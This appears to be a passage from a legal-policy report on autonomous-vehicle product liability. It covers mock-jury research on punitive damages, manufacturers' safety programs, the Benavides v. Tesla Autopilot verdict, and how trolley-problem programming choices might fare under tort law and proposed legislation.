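In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested part of the anger thesis by having 489 people eligible for jury service read about a fatal car accident. The maker could have prevented ten deaths by redesigning the electrical system, at $400 per vehicle or $40 million in total. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensatory damages. Participants read standard jury instructions and said whether they would add punitive damages and, if so, how much. Different groups read different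 accounts of how the company had made its decision.

When the company had done no analysis and thought the risk insignificant, 85% wanted punitive damages and the median award was $1 million. When it had done a cost-benefit analysis that valued each life at $800,000, the median rose to $3.5 million. When it instead used $3 million per life, as federal road-safety regulators then did, the median rose to $10 million. At that value, the redesign cost $40 million for a benefit of $30 million, so the company's decision would pass the risk-utility test.

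Viscusi suspects that jurors anchored on the company's own figure and felt they had to exceed it to get the company's attention. The company's analysis raised the size of the awards but barely changed how many people wanted one. Most were ready to punish a company that had done no such analysis, so callous calculation can't fully explain the awards.

In a follow-up study with 206 people, Viscusi tested explanations that might make the company look better. When the company said that a staff engineer had done the analysis and nobody had used it, 89% still wanted punitive damages, with a median award of $3 million. The most effective explanation was that similar studies had led the company to strengthen the doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives at less cost. Support for punitive damages then fell to 76% and the median to $1 million,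 the same as with no analysis.

How far this carries over to real trials is uncertain. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Robert MacCoun accepted the findings but argued that simulations can show that a bias exists, not how large it is in court. He also doubted Viscusi's explanation that jurors were judging with hindsight, since every participant knew about the accident and only the company's reasoning varied. The participants may simply have believed that it is wrong to let someone die to save money, though which explanation is right matters little to a company facing a verdict.

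### Wu's program

Wu advises makers to start working on safety early. Safer products cause fewer accidents, and when an accident does happen, the company's lawyer can truthfully tell the jury how hard the company tried to make the product safe.

The maker begins with a risk analysis, listing what could go wrong, how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do. It then changes the design to deal with the worst risks first. Wu suggests that engineers imagine defending their choices in court, with the injured person sitting a few feet from the jury.

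The maker should then do more than the law and industry practice require. Jurors may suspect that an industry set its own standards too low, and they expect a manufacturer to know far more about its product than an ordinary person. Wu, following Minick and Kagehiro, says explaining all the testing and checking to jurors often impresses them.

Makers can use several technical standards to structure this work. ISO 31000 describes a general process for managing risk. IEC 61508 covers the safety of electronic systems and software, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Wu says that following them makes a safety program more credible but doesn't guarantee a win. Marchant and Bazzi, who cite Wu on this point, add that failing to follow an applicable standard can count against a company. They also mention ISO 21448, which was still in development in 2020. Unlike ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions,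 it addresses dangers that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, as can happen with an AV.

Insurance moves much of the cost of an accident to the insurer, which pays for the maker's defense as well as for settlements and judgments. Because insurers have little loss data for robots, Wu expects them to start from similar conventional products and write custom policies at first, then offer cheaper standard ones later.

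Makers can also work together to write safety standards, share information about hazards and use their joint buying power to demand safer parts, as long as they stay within antitrust law. Wu advises them to hire jury consultants before any lawsuit to learn what makes jurors angry, and to recruit experts who can explain the technology in court.

The last part of the program is record keeping. A witness who testifies years later that the company cared about safety may sound self-serving, and documents from the time can support the testimony. Wu warns that destroying all design documents of a certain age may be as bad as keeping too many. He recommends archiving "the right documents" but leaves readers to decide which ones those are.

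### When the safety file helps the plaintiff

This program is in some tension with Wu's account of juries. The risk-utility test depends on whether a safer design was worth its cost, so a careful company will want to work that out in advance. In the earlier sensor example, the company could justify leaving out a $900 sensor only with a file in which it valued each death at $13 million. Viscusi's results suggest that such a high value might increase the award.

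Marchant and Bazzi describe three choices for a manufacturer. It can adopt every safety improvement it studies and price itself out of the market, avoid studying improvements and sell a less safe product, or reject some of those it studies and hope they never matter in a lawsuit. They think the problem is especially acute for AVs, because there is always another rare situation to test and pressure to launch.

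GM seems to have tried the second option. Viscusi found no sign that it had done any safety study of the ignition switch, and he quotes a company memo telling staff not to write words such as "defect", "dangerous" or "safety". He hypothesizes that GM learned this from earlier trials in which its own analyses had hurt it, though he admits the causal link is unproven. A simple calculation would have favored a recall. Thirteen deaths, valued at the government's figure of $9.1 million each, come to $118 million, while the recall would have cost an estimated $100 million.

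Even honest records without dollar figures can hurt a company. In interviews after an earlier GM fuel-tank case, where the punitive award was $101 million, jurors repeatedly said of GM that "they knew". Marchant and Bazzi think the biggest risk factor for punitive damages may be a jury's belief that the company hid a known problem or failed to fix it. A hazard report helps the plaintiff unless the file shows that the company then made a repair, in which case it helps the defense.

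Wu's program therefore works best for a company that acts on most of what it finds. When the company rejects an improvement, Viscusi's sequel suggests recording what it did instead. Viscusi himself would prefer a legal safe harbor that stops plaintiffs from introducing sound analyses as evidence.

### Lives saved and robots that betray

At We Robot 2013, an audience member asked whether makers of cars that drive twice as well as humans would still be releasing a product they knew would kill some people. According to Robohub, Wu answered that manufacturers will emphasize the lives they save. Julie Martin pointed out that drug companies have thrived in the same position.

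Martin and Wu saw little in the general questions that was unique to robots, but Martin thought people might react more viscerally when a robot was involved. Marchant and Bazzi later gathered psychological research that supports her. People tend to overestimate new, uncertain risks that they can't control. They also react strongly to "betrayal", where a product meant to protect them does harm. In one study, people would accept double the risk of dying in a crash or fire to avoid a small chance that a safety device would kill them.

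This is a problem for Wu's answer, because the more a maker advertises lives saved, the more a death may look like a broken promise. Jurors also have trouble with accident rates. In an experiment with two chemical companies, mock jurors judged them equally reckless even though one had two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other had two in 50,000. Marchant and Bazzi think this could help AV makers if they have few accidents in total. It could also hurt the maker of a very large fleet with a low accident rate, which will still have many accidents because it drives so many miles.

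They expect punitive damages against AV makers to be larger and more frequent than in past car cases. They advise makers to say openly that AVs will sometimes make mistakes, and to promise to fix each one across the fleet. In 2020 they had no AV verdicts to test this on, but they did have a settled case from San Francisco, where a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving GM car in 2017. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, who sued anyway, and GM settled.

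### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a jury returned a verdict of the size Wu had predicted, in a case about driver assistance rather than a self-driving car. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer, accelerate and brake but requires the driver to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

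The plaintiffs went to trial on design defect and failure to warn, the two claims Wu expects to matter most. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia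 want the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. On the figures above, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still lists the appeal as pending.

The verdict supports Wu's point about juror anger. These jurors put two thirds of the blame on other causes, chiefly a driver who wasn't looking at the road, and still chose to punish the manufacturer with more than four times the compensatory damages. That looks like anger at the company, although the size of an award can't prove what the jurors felt. After the appeal, the manufacturer could also owe far less than the headline figure, as the makers of the Pinto and Vioxx did.

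The Tesla verdict is weaker evidence about fully autonomous vehicles. Tesla could blame the driver, McGee, and the jury partly agreed. The maker of a car with no driver could not do that, but it might also face fewer complaints that it encouraged people to trust a system they needed to watch.

Tesla has since avoided another trial by settling a suit in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver. The terms are confidential, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the plaintiffs to use Elon Musk's public statements about the system as evidence.

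## Can a maker be liable for programming a car to harm one person and save several?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use the case to ask whether killing one person is worse than letting five die. Makers of AVs may face a similar choice, because engineers have to decide in advance how a car will behave when it can't avoid hitting somebody.

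In the abstract of *Autonomous vehicles, trolley problems, and the law*, Wu (2020) says that a maker could be liable to a person its car was designed to steer toward in order to avoid a large group, even if the maker believed this was the ethical choice.

Wu had raised a similar problem in 2015. A car about to crash might have to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Wu pointed out that if a programmer had decided which one the car should hit, that rider could sue over the design decision.

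### Why the one person has a claim

American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so it often matters whether a defendant acted or failed to act. The philosopher Patrick Lin, in IEET's *Here's a Terrible Idea*, imagines a car that takes control from its driver and swerves, saving several people and killing one. Lin calls the swerve an act of killing, and thinks the maker creates liability for itself by following the sensible rule that fewer deaths are better.

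Gurney (2016) agrees in *Crashing into the Unknown*, a law review article on how cars should choose what to hit. If a driver is about to kill five people and the car doesn't take over, the maker probably owes nothing. If the car takes over and kills one person instead, the maker has caused that death. Gurney therefore doubts that any maker would program a car to take over in that situation.

The maker also risks some liability if the car does nothing. Gurney also imagines that the driver has fainted and the car detects that nobody has held the wheel for five seconds, but it doesn't intervene because the maker wanted to limit its liability. The families of the five could argue that this design is defective, and they would have a stronger case if the car could have saved everyone.

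When a computer is already driving, there is little difference between acting and not acting, because the maker's software also controls the car when it goes straight. The maker may then be choosing between being sued by one family if the car swerves and by five families if it doesn't.

The person the car hits might feel that the maker targeted them, and sue for battery, an intentional tort. Intent can include being substantially certain that harm will follow. Gurney thinks this claim should fail, because that rule covers only a particular victim or a small group in one place, and the programmer didn't know who would die or when. Similarly, a baseball player knows that some foul balls will land in the stands, but hitting a fan with one isn't considered battery. The victim would do better to claim that the design was defective.

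### How the maker might still win

Wu thinks that product liability law in some jurisdictions may let a maker program a car to harm one person and save several without being held liable, but he warns that some risk remains. The maker's most promising defense probably rests on the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. In the version that Gurney applies, the victim has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. The obvious alternative is a car that keeps going and kills five people, and it would be hard to convince a jury that this design is safer.

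Much depends on how accurately the car can predict the outcome of each maneuver. Suppose that swerving will certainly kill one person, while braking in a straight line will either save everyone or kill five others. Swerving saves lives on average only if the chance that braking fails is above 20% (one death divided by five). If a failed stop would kill only two of the five, the chance has to be above 50%. The victim's expert will argue that the brakes would probably have worked.

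The maker is more likely to be held liable where the jury judges the car by what an ordinary consumer would expect. According to Gurney, many courts have abandoned this test or limited it to simple products, and California uses it only in cases that people can judge from everyday experience. A juror might think this is such a case, since few people expect a car to leave its lane and drive at them.

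The jury may also be angry that a company decided in advance whom to sacrifice. Gurney urges judges to be reluctant to allow punitive damages here, because the software is meant to reduce harm. A car that killed a baby to avoid damage to itself would be different. But a maker can't rely on every judge to follow Gurney's recommendation.

Some defense lawyers have been more optimistic than Wu. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Isaac Asimov's law and the rise of self-driving cars* (2018) recommends utilitarian programming, which minimizes total harm, as what appears to be the best practice for avoiding or defending product liability suits. The firm argues that the law accepts a reasonable amount of risk as unavoidable. That argument might work under the risk-utility test, but it is weaker against a claim by a pedestrian who was in no danger until the car turned.

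### Necessity, self-defense and sudden emergency

Wu then considers three traditional defenses and concludes that none is effective. The reasons below come from other scholars and the cases.

Necessity is a defense for someone who broke the law to prevent something worse. Gurney explains that in criminal cases the defendant must have chosen the lesser evil, acted against an imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to prevent it, and had no lawful alternative. Courts have almost always refused the defense to people who kill intentionally, although it seems to suit a car that kills one person instead of five. In the English case *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), four sailors had drifted for about nineteen days in a small boat when two of them killed a third so the rest could survive. The court convicted both men of murder, even though the jury found that all four would otherwise have died.

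English judges allowed an exception in 2000, when they let surgeons separate conjoined twins knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one. But the weaker twin would have died within months anyway, and her dependence on her sister was killing them both, whereas the pedestrian in Wu's case would otherwise have been unharmed. The surgeons also got a court's permission before they operated, which a car maker cannot do.

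Courts are more forgiving of damage to property. In *Ruiz v. Forman* (1974), a truck driver was not held liable for damaging someone's property to avoid an oncoming vehicle. A maker could therefore program its cars to hit a fence rather than a person with much less worry about liability.

A designer, who can't know the details of a future crash, would also have difficulty with the requirement that there be no lawful alternative. Litigation & Trial's *Ethical legal dilemmas of self-driving cars* (2015), by a trial lawyer, discusses a car that must run into cargo on the road or swerve into an SUV or a motorcycle. The necessity defense is available only if hitting the cargo wasn't a reasonable option. Courts look closely at such facts. One court let a driver argue necessity because he was looking for a phone to get urgent medical help for his mother, while another refused to allow the defense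 for a driver who was going to buy Tylenol for a feverish daughter.

Gurney thinks prosecuting makers would be impractical and wrong, because the manager who chose to minimize harm meant well and knew nothing of the particular crash. Even if prosecutors agree, the victim's family can still sue for money, which is the risk that concerns Wu.

Self-defense is an even poorer fit. It allows people to use force against someone who threatens them or another person. The lone pedestrian isn't threatening anyone, and the company that wrote the software isn't in danger. The legal scholar George Christie pointed out in 1999 that treating a killing like this as justified would also mean that the victim's own friends and family had no right to stop it.

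The sudden emergency doctrine protects people who make a poor choice because they have no time to think. In *Freedom from Control, Freedom from Choice?*, Krauss retells a 1941 New York case in which an armed robber jumped into a taxi. The driver braked and leapt out, and the moving cab injured a mother and her children on the sidewalk. The court found that the driver was not negligent.

Gurney notes that some states have abolished or restricted this doctrine, and that it doesn't help a defendant whose own negligence caused the emergency, such as a maker whose brakes failed. But Gurney thinks a maker might want to use it, for example if its car swerves into a school bus to avoid another driver who has pulled out to overtake. Wu's more pessimistic view seems right for deliberate choices. Lin, whom Gurney quotes, says that programmers "do not operate under the sanctuary of reasonable instincts".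 They may have had months to think about what the taxi driver had to decide in a second.

### Avoiding collisions instead

Wu concludes that, under current law, maximizing collision avoidance appears to minimize legal risk, so the maker should focus on keeping the car from hitting anyone rather than on ranking possible victims.

This fits with the common objection that real cars rarely face clear choices between one life and five. Litigation & Trial (2016) argues that slowing down and avoiding everything is usually best for the people inside the car and for everyone else. A car could make matters worse by delaying braking while it tries to resolve a dilemma, or by accelerating onto a sidewalk to escape the cars behind it and hitting pedestrians it hadn't detected. ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, objects that trolley cases assume the outcomes are certain, when a car on the road can't predict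 with certainty that a particular collision would be fatal.

Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* argues that the question of whom a car should kill has distracted people from harder technical problems. One influential working group briefly listed the trolley problem among the biggest barriers to full automation. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), a Stanford researcher argues that the existing social contract around driving should apply to AVs and essentially solves the trolley problem.

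*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes how philosophers still disagree about how useful the comparison with the trolley problem is. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) rejects four arguments for ignoring trolley cases, including that they won't happen. Even very rare events can matter to a maker. If a choice like this came up once in every billion miles, it would come up ten times a year in a fleet that drove ten billion miles annually.

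The realism objection therefore supports Wu's practical advice but doesn't refute his answer on liability. The advice doesn't settle what a car should do when it can't avoid every collision. The maker could leave that decision to the human, but Gurney doubts that a driver could take over in time, and some cars will have no driver.

Gurney uses financial incentives to show how a maker might program its cars if it thought only about liability. The car would hit a Toyota Camry rather than a Mercedes of about the same size, because the Camry costs less to repair, so the programming might end up protecting the rich. It would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the rider with the helmet is likely to suffer less harm, and this would in effect penalize that rider for being careful. The car might drive its own passenger off a bridge to spare a school bus full of children,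 but it probably wouldn't sacrifice the passenger for one child, since few people would buy a car that did.

### What legislation could change

Wu sees special legislation or regulation as the only effective protection for a maker that wants to program an ethical choice. Regulation might have to be quite specific to work. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a safety standard doesn't exempt a maker from common-law liability, although the Supreme Court has held that a federal standard can override state claims that conflict with it. A rule that required cars to minimize deaths would therefore probably protect makers better than one that allowed it.

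Agreeing on the rule would be difficult. The law firm Alston & Bird (2017) doubts that federal regulators or the states could solve the problem, because consumers want other people to have utilitarian cars but don't want to ride in one. The firm would require each buyer to choose the car's moral settings. Lin considers adjustable settings a terrible idea, and a buyer's choice wouldn't bind the pedestrian, who never agreed to it.

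A statute might also affect how jurors see the maker. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, told some people that the law required driverless cars to minimize casualties without favoring their own passengers. These people were more likely to believe that sacrificing the passenger was morally required. Jurors might be less angry at a maker that followed a legal rule, though Huang's result concerns a passenger rather than a bystander.

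California has since passed a law on AI liability, but it doesn't give makers the protection Wu had in mind. AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That argument would be little use in Wu's case anyway, because the car did what its maker designed it to do.

Other scholars have proposed broader changes, mainly to make sure victims get paid. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, would keep ordinary product liability for most AV accidents but add strict liability, with no need to prove a defect, for accidents nobody can explain. In Vladeck's example, a car programmed to always avoid hitting people, even by steering into a wall, instead brakes gently and hits a woman who has run into the road.

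Vladeck argues for strict liability because a blameless victim shouldn't bear the loss, and the companies behind the car can spread the cost through its price. Strict liability would also avoid the expense of litigating complex technology, and a predictable rule might encourage innovation. The companies that made the car and its components could share the cost, or the law could treat the car as a legal person with its own insurance.

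This wouldn't settle Wu's case, where the cause of the accident is clear. A federal vaccine program that Vladeck mentions in passing may be a better model. A tax on vaccine sales pays for a fund that compensates children injured by certain vaccines, and most claims end without a lawsuit. A similar fund for AVs could pay the pedestrian's family while protecting a maker that followed an approved crash rule.

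Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, go further than Vladeck. They want a new system that gives makers of highly automated vehicles substantial financial responsibility for accidents and compensates victims adequately. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* compares the compromise this would require to the one between labor and management that produced workers' compensation a century ago.

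If a maker had to pay for every death its cars caused, whether or not the design was defective, it would have a financial reason to prefer one death to five. At $13 million a death, swerving would cost it $13 million and going straight $65 million. It would still have the incentive Gurney describes, to hit the person whose death would cost it least, unless the system paid the same amount for every victim.
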